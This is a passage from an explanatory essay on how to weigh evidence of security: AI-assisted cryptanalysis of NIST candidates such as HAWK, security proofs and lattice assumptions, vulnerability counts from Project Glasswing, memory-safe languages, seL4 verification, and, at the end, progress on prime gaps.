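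No standard included either scheme, so the competition protected users from both. It did much less to warn people which candidates were vulnerable. SIKE had survived more than four years of the contest, and the idea behind it had been public since 2011. The theorem needed to break SIKE was older still, but it belonged to a branch of mathematics that few cryptanalysts knew.

### HAWK

In 2022 NIST also announced a separate contest for digital signatures, mainly to find alternatives to schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. It would still consider new lattice schemes if they were much more efficient than the ones it had just chosen, according to PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). HAWK was such a scheme, with fast signing and compact keys. It was one of nine candidates that advanced to the third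 round on May 14, 2026, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), and the only one based on lattices.

HAWK's secret key is a set of vectors between points of a lattice. The public key gives the lengths of those vectors and the angles between them. Anyone who finds vectors that fit the public key can forge signatures, but the time needed to search for them rises exponentially with the number of dimensions. In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles showed that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of the lattice (a transformation that maps it onto itself) could search in about half as many dimensions. They did not know how to find such a symmetry from a public key, and said that their result did not affect HAWK.

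Straznickas and Weis report in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that Claude Mythos Preview found the missing step. The numbers behind HAWK's lattice have a natural symmetry that reverses the sign of half their coordinates. The attack uses this sign reversal to build a smaller lattice from the public key alone. One of the shortest vectors in the smaller lattice reveals the symmetry van Gent and Pulles needed, and their method then recovers a working key.

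| Version | Search dimension, designers' estimate | Search dimension, new attack | Work before | Work after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211 | 129 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 452 | 257 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 940 | 513 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers provided as a target. Straznickas and Weis recovered two HAWK-256 keys, each within a few hours on one 96-core server, and checked that signatures made with the recovered keys passed HAWK's verification software. The work figures for HAWK-256 come from a cruder formula than the gate counts in the other two rows, so they are not directly comparable. Nobody can run the attack on HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024, but HAWK-512 would count as broken under Bernstein's definition because 2^108 gates is far below the 2^143 that NIST estimates for AES-128.

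Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing, according to Anthropic. The supervisor had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on how to organize the project. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the central idea as infeasible before another found a way to make it work.

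Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day, according to the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026). The unsigned article *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) summarizes their statement on NIST's forum, in which they confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the search and concluded that restoring the lost security would make HAWK too large and slow to be worthwhile. Neither that article nor The Hacker News found an independent team that had repeated the whole attack. But the designers had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake, so their withdrawal is good evidence that they didn't find one.

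### What years of human review are worth

HAWK failed after passing two rounds of expert review, which raises the question of how much such review shows about a scheme's security. Surviving years of review is weak evidence that a scheme is free of flaws the usual reviewers would probably miss. An attacker with different knowledge or more patience could still find such a flaw in a week. Two people who knew the relevant theorem, for example, broke SIKE.

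Human experts might well have found HAWK's weakness within a few years. Van Gent told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that, looking back, only "one modest step" had been missing from his and Pulles's work. Green writes on Cryptography Engineering that the attack makes thorough use of familiar tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a second team, using the model GPT-5.6, attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route at about the same time. If human experts were that close, the model mainly sped up a search that was already under way, and it depended on what human reviewers had published.

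The AES result supports the idea that long review still has some value. For about the same money, the same model only sped up an existing attack on seven rounds of AES. AES had faced more than 25 years of public attack, and HAWK about four. But the difference may also come from their designs. Green argues that designers can make ciphers like AES as messy as they please, while public-key schemes, such as HAWK, need a neat mathematical structure that attackers can exploit. These two results cannot show how much of the difference came from the extra years of review.

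So people should still give weight to years of human review, but less than they did before 2026, particularly for young public-key schemes that few experts have studied. NIST could gather more evidence cheaply by having AI models attack every candidate before each round and publishing what they tried, including the failures. Green thinks the timing is fortunate, because many replacements for older public-key schemes are still under review and can fail without harming anyone.

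The same approach could help settle whether the candidates NIST dropped were really safer or just neglected. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that models tested for CryptanalysisBench found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, one of the 20 designs that NIST dropped after round one although nobody had broken them. An error in a proof is not an attack, so Bernstein's count stays the same, but it suggests that some of those designs had not been read carefully.

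SQIsign, another of the nine signature candidates, uses isogenies as SIKE did, but it doesn't publish the extra points that made SIKE vulnerable, so the 2022 attack doesn't apply to it. In the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), John Preuß Mattsson quotes NIST as saying that a main challenge for both HAWK and SQIsign would be to understand their "relatively novel security assumptions". The attack on HAWK doesn't apply to isogenies. But HAWK had passed the same two rounds of review as SQIsign, and now that HAWK has failed, passing those rounds is weaker evidence that SQIsign is strong.

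## What does a security proof add to the record of attacks?

The "security assumptions" that NIST mentioned in connection with HAWK and SQIsign come from security proofs. Nobody has proved outright that a public-key scheme is secure, and anyone who did would settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. Cryptographers instead prove that breaking a scheme would solve a mathematical problem they believe is hard. They call such a proof a reduction. The unproved belief that nobody can solve the problem efficiently is a hardness assumption.

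### A small reduction

Michael Rabin published an early security proof in 1979. In his encryption scheme, the recipient picks two large secret primes and publishes their product, *N*. To encrypt a number, a sender squares it, divides by *N* and sends the remainder. The recipient uses the primes to decrypt it. Rabin proved that anyone who can decrypt messages without the primes can also factor *N*, and mathematicians know of no efficient way to factor a large *N* on an ordinary computer.

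Take the primes 7 and 11, so that *N* is 77, and suppose somebody has an attack program that undoes the encryption. Anyone can use it to factor 77:

1. Pick a random number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
2. Give the attack program 23 and nothing else. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the program returns one of them.
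3. Suppose it returns 45. Then 77 divides 45² − 10², which equals 35 × 55. It divides neither 35 nor 55 alone, so each of them must contain one of its primes. The greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7.
4. If the program returns 10 or 67, which is 77 − 10, this calculation reveals nothing. Pick another number and try again.

The program's input doesn't show which of the four numbers was the original, so half of its answers are useful, and it takes two runs on average to get a useful one. A fast attack on Rabin's scheme would therefore give a fast way to factor *N*, so if nobody can factor *N* quickly, nobody has such an attack.

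### Loose reductions

A reduction that runs the attack program twice loses only one bit of security, but many reductions lose far more. Suppose a scheme has 2^40 users, about a trillion, and an attacker needs to break only one user's key. The person writing the proof often has to guess which user the attacker will choose and hide the hard problem in that user's key. The guess is right about once in 2^40 attempts, so solving the problem takes about 2^40 runs of the attack.

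If the problem takes 2^128 operations to solve, the attack must take at least 2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88 operations, so the proof guarantees 88 bits of security instead of 128. The imaginary billion machines that needed eleven billion years to try every AES-128 key could do 2^88 operations in under four days.

A loose reduction doesn't mean that a 2^88 attack exists, since the scheme may be stronger than anyone can prove, but sometimes there is such an attack. If 2^40 people encrypt the same known message, each with a different AES-128 key, an attacker can check each guessed key against all the ciphertexts at once and expect to find somebody's key after about 2^88 guesses. Designers can make up for the loss by basing the scheme on a 168-bit problem, but this makes keys larger and the scheme slower.

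### What a proof leaves open

A security proof covers only the attackers in its definition of security. The proof for Rabin's scheme covers an attacker who sees the public key and encrypted messages, but not one who can also have the owner decrypt numbers of his choice. If the public key is 77, this stronger attacker can square 10, divide by 77, send the owner the remainder, 23, and receive 45, another square root of 23. From the difference between 45 and 10, he can calculate 7, a factor of 77, which gives him the secret key. The proof of security against the weaker attacker uses these same steps, with an attack program in place of the owner.

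The proof may also be wrong. OCB2 encrypts long messages with a cipher such as AES and adds a tag that lets the recipient detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that forging a message would require breaking the underlying cipher, and it became an international standard in 2009. In October 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who gets one suitable message encrypted can turn the result into a different message that the recipient always accepts. Others soon extended the attack to read encrypted messages.

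The attack did not break AES. OCB2 masks both the input and the output of the cipher for most blocks of a message, but only the input for the last block. Rogaway's proof relied on a result that holds only if an attacker never gets the cipher to use the same mask in both ways, and an attacker on OCB2 can do that. The attack needs almost no computation, yet the proof had been accepted for 14 years.

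### Koblitz and Menezes against their critics

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes questioned the practical value of security proofs in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004) and many later papers. They object that the word "proof" gives users more confidence than a conditional result deserves, and that many reductions are too loose to guarantee anything at the key sizes people use. They also think a proof can lead designers to remove useful precautions. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a revision of a key-agreement protocol that Menezes had helped design. Krawczyk argued from his proof that users could skip a slow check on each other's public keys. Menezes then found an error in the proof, and attacks that worked because the check was missing.

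Oded Goldreich, a theoretical computer scientist, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that Koblitz and Menezes misunderstood the research they were criticizing. Defenders of proofs point out that an occasional false proof is no reason to stop writing them. Writing a proof forces designers to state exactly which attacks their scheme should withstand, and even a loose reduction is some evidence that attackers can't break the scheme without solving the hard problem.

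Advocates and critics of security proofs both argue from examples. Bernstein quotes one advocate's claim that design errors "usually" lead to attacks that bypass the hard problem, and finds only isolated anecdotes to support it. He makes the same complaint about a survey of failures among "provably secure" schemes, because the survey doesn't count the failures among other schemes or the total number of schemes of each kind. Twenty failures among 40 proved schemes would be a much worse record than twenty among 2,000. Neither side had compared the failure rates when Bernstein wrote in 2023.

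A comparison would also need a rule for which proofs count. Bernstein notes that a designer can always prove that scheme X is as secure as scheme X, which is true but useless. If the rule requires a reduction from a hard problem, someone has to decide which problems are hard.

A security proof can make the record of failed attacks more useful, but it cannot replace it. Cryptographers still judge whether the underlying problem is hard mostly from that record. If the security of 50 schemes reduces tightly to one problem, cryptanalysts can concentrate on that problem. Each year they fail to solve it counts in favor of all 50 schemes, although a solution could break them all at once.

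### Lattice problems

Many of the new schemes meant to resist quantum computers rest on a problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Someone picks a list of secret numbers and publishes many equations about them, each slightly wrong. School algebra would recover the secret from exact equations, but here each step combines the errors until they hide the answer. The best known attacks turn the equations into a lattice and search it for unusually short vectors. The time this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

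Regev also gave a reduction showing that anyone who can solve random LWE problems could use a quantum computer to find fairly short vectors in every lattice, even the hardest. This is good evidence that randomly chosen keys are not an unusually easy case. But Chatterjee, Koblitz, Menezes and Sarkar calculated in 2016 that in 1,024 dimensions the reduction loses a factor of about 2^504, so it guarantees nothing at practical sizes.

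Designers therefore choose key sizes by estimating how much computation known attacks need. For example, NIST standardized Kyber as ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys. Bernstein reports that Kyber's designers estimated that breaking the smallest version would take 2^151 gates, but said the figure could be off by a factor of up to 2^16 in either direction. That range includes values below NIST's threshold of 2^143. Bernstein adds that a later improvement lowered the estimate by a factor of almost 2^10, and that the designers had not updated their range.

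Researchers also test these estimates on smaller problems. XJTLU, a university in China, announced in 2026 that its team had solved Kyber-256-k1, the largest Kyber challenge anyone had solved, using the equivalent of 15 months on one graphics card.

The record of attacks includes a false alarm. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a quantum algorithm that would have solved some LWE problems efficiently, though not at the settings Kyber uses. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) mentions "a proper scare" over a new quantum algorithm around that time. Within eight days of Chen's post, two researchers had independently found an error that he could not repair.

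ML-KEM uses a more compact version of LWE. With 512 secret numbers, ordinary LWE needs a table of 512 × 512 coefficients, or 262,144 independent numbers. ML-KEM-512 builds its table from four square blocks, in which every row is a shifted copy of the row above with one sign reversed, so 1,024 numbers determine the whole table. Cryptographers call the resulting lattices structured lattices, or module lattices. Agreeing on a key with ML-KEM-768, the middle version, takes 2,272 bytes of communication, according to Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* (2025). FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, needs about 31,000 bytes at a similar security level.

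An attacker might be able to exploit the repetition. The Kyber designers answered that the best known attacks "do not make use of the structure in the lattice" (quoted in Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog, 2026). That was true, but it described only the attacks people had found so far.

### The papers of November 30, 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that does use the structure. It solves some versions of the problems behind ML-KEM and NIST's main new signature standard, ML-DSA, in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger.

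An algorithm can be faster in this sense and still be useless at the sizes used in practice. Suppose an old attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2^(0.3*n*) operations and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). At size 256, the old attack takes about 2^77 operations and the new one takes 2^512. At size 65,536, the old attack takes about 2^19,661 and the new one takes 2^4,096.

On November 16, Anthropic showed its results to several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the group judged that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks require far less computation and are already impractical.

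The way the standards increase security also limits the new algorithm's effect. The algorithm gains its advantage when the blocks in the table get larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks. If designers had planned to enlarge the blocks instead, the extra security against quantum computers would have been much smaller than they believed.

Nobody can confirm the attack by running it because the necessary computers don't exist, as Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, pointed out in The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic's AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. The evidence for the attack is itself a proof, and could contain a mistake like the one in OCB2 or in Chen's paper. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic reduced this risk by publishing a version of the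 main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. People still have to confirm that the Lean version matches the paper's claims.

### Lower confidence without a break

In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic says it still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available, but that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. It calls the results "a limited signal" that someone may find weaknesses there later. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, these papers show how solving one lattice problem helps solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing attacks work. CIRG agreed that this was meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices, partly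 because Anthropic had looked for better attacks on them and found none.

Both changes can be reasonable even though no attack on a real system became easier. Suppose a cryptographer saw a 5 percent chance that structured lattices have a flaw that will one day be practical to exploit. Suppose researchers would find a theoretical attack like this one 60 percent of the time if such a flaw exists, and 20 percent of the time if it doesn't. The discovery then raises the chance of a practical flaw to about 14 percent. If unstructured lattices also began at 5 percent, and the search had a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw if one existed, finding nothing lowers the figure to about 3.6 percent. These numbers are made up, and the real ones are a matter of judgment, so experts can accept the same theorem and disagree about how worried to be.

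Commentators disagreed about how serious the attacks were. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called the release a "complete nothingburger", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described the attacks as "for now galactic, but nevertheless serious" in CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that he feared technology would eventually be able to exploit the weakness because AI is making mathematical discoveries so quickly.

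Mumtaz is right about present systems, and Cloudflare researchers who analyzed the method on December 1 also concluded that it needs hardware far beyond anything that exists. But a theoretical attack can be an early warning, as earlier ones were for MD5 and SHA-1, and CIRG expects improvements to this one soon. It is not yet clear whether they will reduce the computing resources needed to break the actual standards. The attack on HAWK four months earlier had also exploited a symmetry of structured lattices. IT-Administrator mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that need only ordinary computers, but doesn't say how much computation they require, so their importance is hard to judge.

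CIRG recommended that people keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break today's public-key systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It also advised choosing the highest security level that is practical and combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break all of them. It asked standards bodies to approve more varied designs, even if they are less efficient, and AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each. Yaroslav Rosomakho, chief scientist at the security company Zscaler, told MeriTalk that one measure of an organization's readiness is how quickly it can respond when the recommended algorithms change.

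## How can security engineers tell whether systems are getting safer?

A cipher is a short, fixed procedure. AES has not changed since 2001, so every failed attack on it adds to the same record. A bank's computer system changes every week as engineers install updates, connect new services and give access to new staff, so the results of last year's tests may no longer apply. A bank also has no equivalent of a cipher's security margin, because there is no standard way to remove a third of its defenses and see whether the rest hold.

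An attacker can also choose the weakest part of a system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's effort to find flaws in important software, describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge certificates and impersonate a bank's website, although the signature scheme was sound. Other attackers target people rather than software. The update also describes a thief who took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer, which the bank stopped. A stronger cipher would not have prevented either attack.

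### What a breach can settle

A breach can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. Herley concludes that advice of the form "you must do X to be secure" can't be refuted, because refuting it would require finding a system known to be secure without X. New attacks give engineers reasons to add defenses, but no observation can prove a defense unnecessary, so useless rules accumulate.

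Herley's example is the advice to use a different random password for every account. A user with 100 accounts and 40-bit passwords would have to memorize every password and which account it belongs to, a total of 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 digits of pi.

The milder claim that X "improves security" is also hard to refute. Lifeboats, for example, make no difference to how passengers fare until the ship sinks. Herley proposes stating in advance when a defense should make a visible difference, then comparing outcomes. But if an attack hits one user in a million each year, the comparison requires millions of users and several years.

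Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, find that security researchers seldom make such comparisons. They reject the excuse that adaptive opponents make security a special case, since biologists also study pathogens that evolve. They want researchers to say what evidence would prove them wrong and then look for it. In 1978 Robert Morris and Ken Thompson recommended passwords with digits and special characters, assuming that users would then choose random-looking strings. Hardly anyone checked this assumption for three decades. When researchers studied real passwords, including anonymized data on 70 million Yahoo users, they found it was false.

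In 2017 NIST advised websites to drop these rules, so evidence can sometimes lead people to abandon a defense. The studies only had to show that the stated reason for the rules was wrong, not that any simple password was secure, which Herley rightly considers impossible to show.

To be trusted, a numerical measure of security would need to predict later breaches. In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), Vilhelm Verendel reviewed attempts from 1981 to 2008 to measure security numerically. Researchers had borrowed methods from computer science, economics and reliability theory, but Verendel found it "strikingly unclear" whether most of them were valid. Adam Shostack, a security engineer, replied in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (Shostack + Friends Blog) that the hypothesis that numbers can correctly represent security was too broad. No number correctly represents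 a person's health either, yet many aspects of health are worth measuring. Doctors trust blood pressure, for example, because it predicts strokes.

### Counting vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The number found in a year depends on how many exist and how well people search for them. If a program has 1,000 vulnerabilities and reviewers find 2 percent of them, they report 20. If developers cut the total to 500 the next year, but reviewers with better tools find 10 percent, the reviewers report 50. The number reported has more than doubled, although the program has half as many vulnerabilities.

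Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and fewer for the web servers Apache and Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of people making them. More people may have produced more fixes, or more flaws may have drawn in more people. Either way, the number of fixes alone isn't enough to tell how many flaws were left.

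In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2004), Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding and fixing flaws makes systems safer. Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if attackers would otherwise have found it. Fixing 100 flaws removes half of what attackers might find in a program with 200, but only a tenth of a percent in a program with 100,000. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its published fix and exploit it on machines that nobody has updated. If the supply of flaws were small, reports should become rarer as it ran out. Rescorla looked for such a decline in several operating systems and could not rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate.

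In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter looked for the same decline in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security work. They used a version from 1998 as their baseline and followed the system for 7.5 years and 15 versions. A raw count of vulnerabilities mixes old flaws, which gradually run out, with new ones added in each release, so they worked out which version had introduced each of 140 reported vulnerabilities.

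Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62 percent) had been there since the baseline, as had 61 percent of the lines of code in the final version. Ozment and Schechter found strong statistical evidence that people were reporting these old vulnerabilities less often over time. The decline was slow, since people took at least 2.6 years to find half of them. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with age, but newer code was not necessarily more secure than older code had been when it was new.

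These results count against Rescorla's worry, but people may also have reported fewer old flaws because they had stopped looking for them. In 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. The flaw had been in the code since about 1999, which covers nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied and two decades after it. One old flaw doesn't disprove the trend they found, but that trend covered only flaws that people knew how to find at the time.

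### The ten thousand flaws of Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that within a month they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

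Nearly all of the increase must come from better searching, because Firefox did not become ten times worse in two releases. The flaws already existed when the counts were low, so the low counts were poor evidence of safety.

Anthropic also searched open-source software itself and publishes running totals. According to Anthropic (2026), its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087, some without outside review, to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629. Anthropic calls the number of confirmed flaws only "one proxy for impact" and considers the number of fixes more reliable, though fixes take longer.

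Even simple totals were hard to keep accurate. The number of reported flaws was lower in November than in October, mainly because Anthropic had found many duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Severity is even harder to measure. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. Anthropic's update gives no similar comparison for the partners' 10,000 findings.

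In his blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier objects that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, because attackers could use them. It instead publishes a hash of each finding, so outsiders can later check the full description against it. The hash keeps Anthropic from quietly rewriting a finding, but it doesn't show that an unreviewed finding is correct.

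Software becomes safer only when maintainers fix a flaw and users install the fix. Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the reported flaws by November, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Meanwhile, other companies are likely to build models that can find the same flaws.

### The cost of an attack

Engineers can also estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to break into a system. In 2002 Stuart Schechter proposed measuring this with a market. If a company publicly offers $100,000 for a new vulnerability and nobody claims the money, finding one probably costs more than that, unless the finders have a better buyer.

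Many companies now pay such rewards, called bug bounties. Apple's top reward was $200,000 in 2016, $1 million in 2019 and $2 million in 2025. Brokers who resell attacks to governments advertise higher prices. In 2019 Zerodium offered $2 million for a way to take over an iPhone without any action by its owner, and in 2024 Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for similar attacks.

The rise in these prices may mean that iPhones are getting harder to break into, but it could also mean that governments want more attacks. A fall in prices can be easier to interpret. In May 2020 Zerodium said it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone attack for a few months because it had received too many. Advertised prices are also only offers, and actual sales are usually secret.

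A more direct method is to hire people to break in and time them. In 1993, Littlewood and several colleagues proposed measuring the effort attackers spend before a breach, much as reliability engineers measure operating time before a failure. Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson tried this in the 1990s by having students attack a university computer system. Once the students had learned the basics, breaches occurred roughly at random at a steady rate. An average time to breach was therefore meaningful for similar attackers, though it would not predict how long an intelligence agency would need.

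Any such figure also depends on which routes of attack are considered. If breaking into a bank's software costs $2 million and bribing a clerk costs $20,000, doubling the first cost doesn't make the bank safer, because attackers can still bribe the clerk. Similarly, testers who are allowed to attack only the website can measure only the website's security, and the bank may be much easier to enter some other way.

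A system can also become easier or harder to attack without changing. Anthropic claims that AI models have sharply reduced the money, effort and skill needed to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. A bank that changed nothing between 2025 and 2026 probably became easier to attack, which made its customers less safe, but its engineers may have done nothing wrong. To judge their work, the bank would need the same attackers to try both the old system and the new one.

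### Removing a class of flaw

Programs written in C and C++ can write past the end of the memory they have reserved, or keep using memory after releasing it. Attackers can sometimes use these memory errors to run their own code. About two-thirds of the flaws with public CVE identifiers on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors because its compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, rejects code that might contain them.

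Google began writing more of Android, its phone operating system, in memory-safe languages around 2019 but left most of the old code alone. It reported 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022. These made up 76 percent of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019, 24 percent in 2024 and less than 20 percent in 2025.

The number fell fast even though the old code remained, because vulnerabilities tend to be in recent code. Dana (2024), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, quotes a study of open-source projects which found that vulnerabilities were on average younger than the code around them. It also found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer vulnerabilities over time. Changing the language of new code therefore removes the main source of new vulnerabilities, while people go on fixing the old ones.

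A falling share could also mean that other kinds of flaw had become more common, and a falling count could mean that people had stopped looking. Google's comparison of the languages is better evidence. In November 2025 it reported finding one potential memory-safety vulnerability, before release, in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The shorter time people have had to search the Rust code is unlikely to explain a difference of more than a thousandfold. A known reason for the difference is that Rust's compiler checks every line, whether or not anyone looks for flaws in it, except where programmers have explicitly switched off some of the checks.

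Rust doesn't prevent the many attacks that don't involve memory. One critical flaw listed on Anthropic's dashboard let an attacker become an administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without logging in, and Rocket.Chat is already written in a memory-safe language. If memory errors become scarce, attackers will put more effort into flaws like this one, so a company should expect its total losses to fall by a smaller percentage than its memory errors.

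### What the seL4 proof covers

Formal verification can exclude more kinds of flaw. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, which decides what memory and devices each program may use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that the C code of the seL4 microkernel does exactly what its specification requires. *SoK* (2024), a review of guarantees in software security, describes seL4 as the first formally verified microkernel. The proof took about 200,000 lines to cover about 8,700 lines of code, and a computer checked every step of it. The team found 144 bugs in the C code during this work, while testing had found 16.

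The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and about 600 lines of low-level assembly code worked correctly. The team later proved that the specification keeps programs from reading or altering each other's data without permission. They also checked the compiled code for one type of processor against the C code, so users of that version no longer had to trust the compiler.

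In January 2018 researchers published Meltdown, an attack that let ordinary programs on many Intel processors read memory reserved for the operating system. It worked against seL4 on those processors until the developers added a workaround. The proof contained no error, but the hardware did not behave as the proof assumed. Programs can also leak secrets through timing, such as when one program can tell from its own delays what another has been doing. The original specification did not mention time, and in 2014 David Cock and colleagues measured such leaks on seL4. The developers report that the defects found since 2009 lie in these assumptions or in unproved parts, not in the properties they proved.

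Herley and van Oorschot write that a formal guarantee is valuable because it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". After Meltdown, engineers knew which assumption had failed and could repair or narrow the claim. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) recommends that all security claims develop this way, through counterexamples, as the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do.

Attacks also provide some evidence. In 2015 a US military research program gave a team of professional hackers six weeks to attack an unmanned helicopter that used seL4. They started with control of one program on board but could not break out of it to disrupt the flight.

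The main drawback is the amount of work required. The original proof took about 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying the five million lines of Rust in Android would take more than 11,000 person-years, although newer tools may be faster. Most systems can have a verified core at best, and an attacker can still attack everything around it.

### Separating safety from effort

Vulnerability counts mostly depend on how hard people look, but engineers can partly correct for this by having two teams search the same program independently. Suppose each team finds 100 flaws, and ten of them are found by both. The second team found a tenth of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a tenth of all the flaws, which puts the total near 1,000. If each team again finds 100 flaws a year later and 50 are found by both, the estimate falls to about 200. The overlap would also help answer Rescorla's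 question, because a high overlap means attackers would probably have found many of the flaws that defenders fixed.

The estimate is too low if both teams find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, as two copies of one AI model probably would. But different companies' models now search much of the same software, and the overlap between their findings would be more useful than another total of flaws found. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had already fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it, so some overlap exists.

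Memory-safe languages and formal proofs give better evidence of safety because they rule out flaws whether or not anyone is looking for them. That evidence applies only to the code and the kinds of attack they cover. For a whole system, the most useful measure for the owner is the cost of attacking it. A company could estimate its progress by paying equally skilled testers, with the same tools and the same amount of time, to attack last year's system and this year's by any route a criminal might use, including through its staff. The result would still apply only to attackers no better than the testers.

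## How do mathematicians judge whether an open problem is getting closer to a solution?

Mathematicians have no direct test of how close they are to a proof, so they look for indirect signs. These include evidence that a conjecture (a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved) is true, and evidence that somebody is close to proving it. The evidence that a conjecture is true can be overwhelming even when there is almost none that a proof is close.

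### Gaps between primes

The twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. A weaker claim is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most some fixed number. Nobody had proved this for any number until 2013, when Yitang Zhang proved it for 70 million.

The proofs start from a pattern such as *n*, *n* + 2, *n* + 6. For a long enough pattern, mathematicians can show that at least two of its members are prime for infinitely many values of *n*. Those two primes can't be further apart than the pattern's first and last members, so a proof that works for a shorter pattern gives a smaller bound on the gap between them.

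| Year | Who | Numbers in the pattern | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Yitang Zhang | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| 2013 | James Maynard | 105 | 600 |
| 2014 | Polymath, an open online collaboration | 50 | 246 |
| 2026 | Julia Stadlmann | 49 | 240 |

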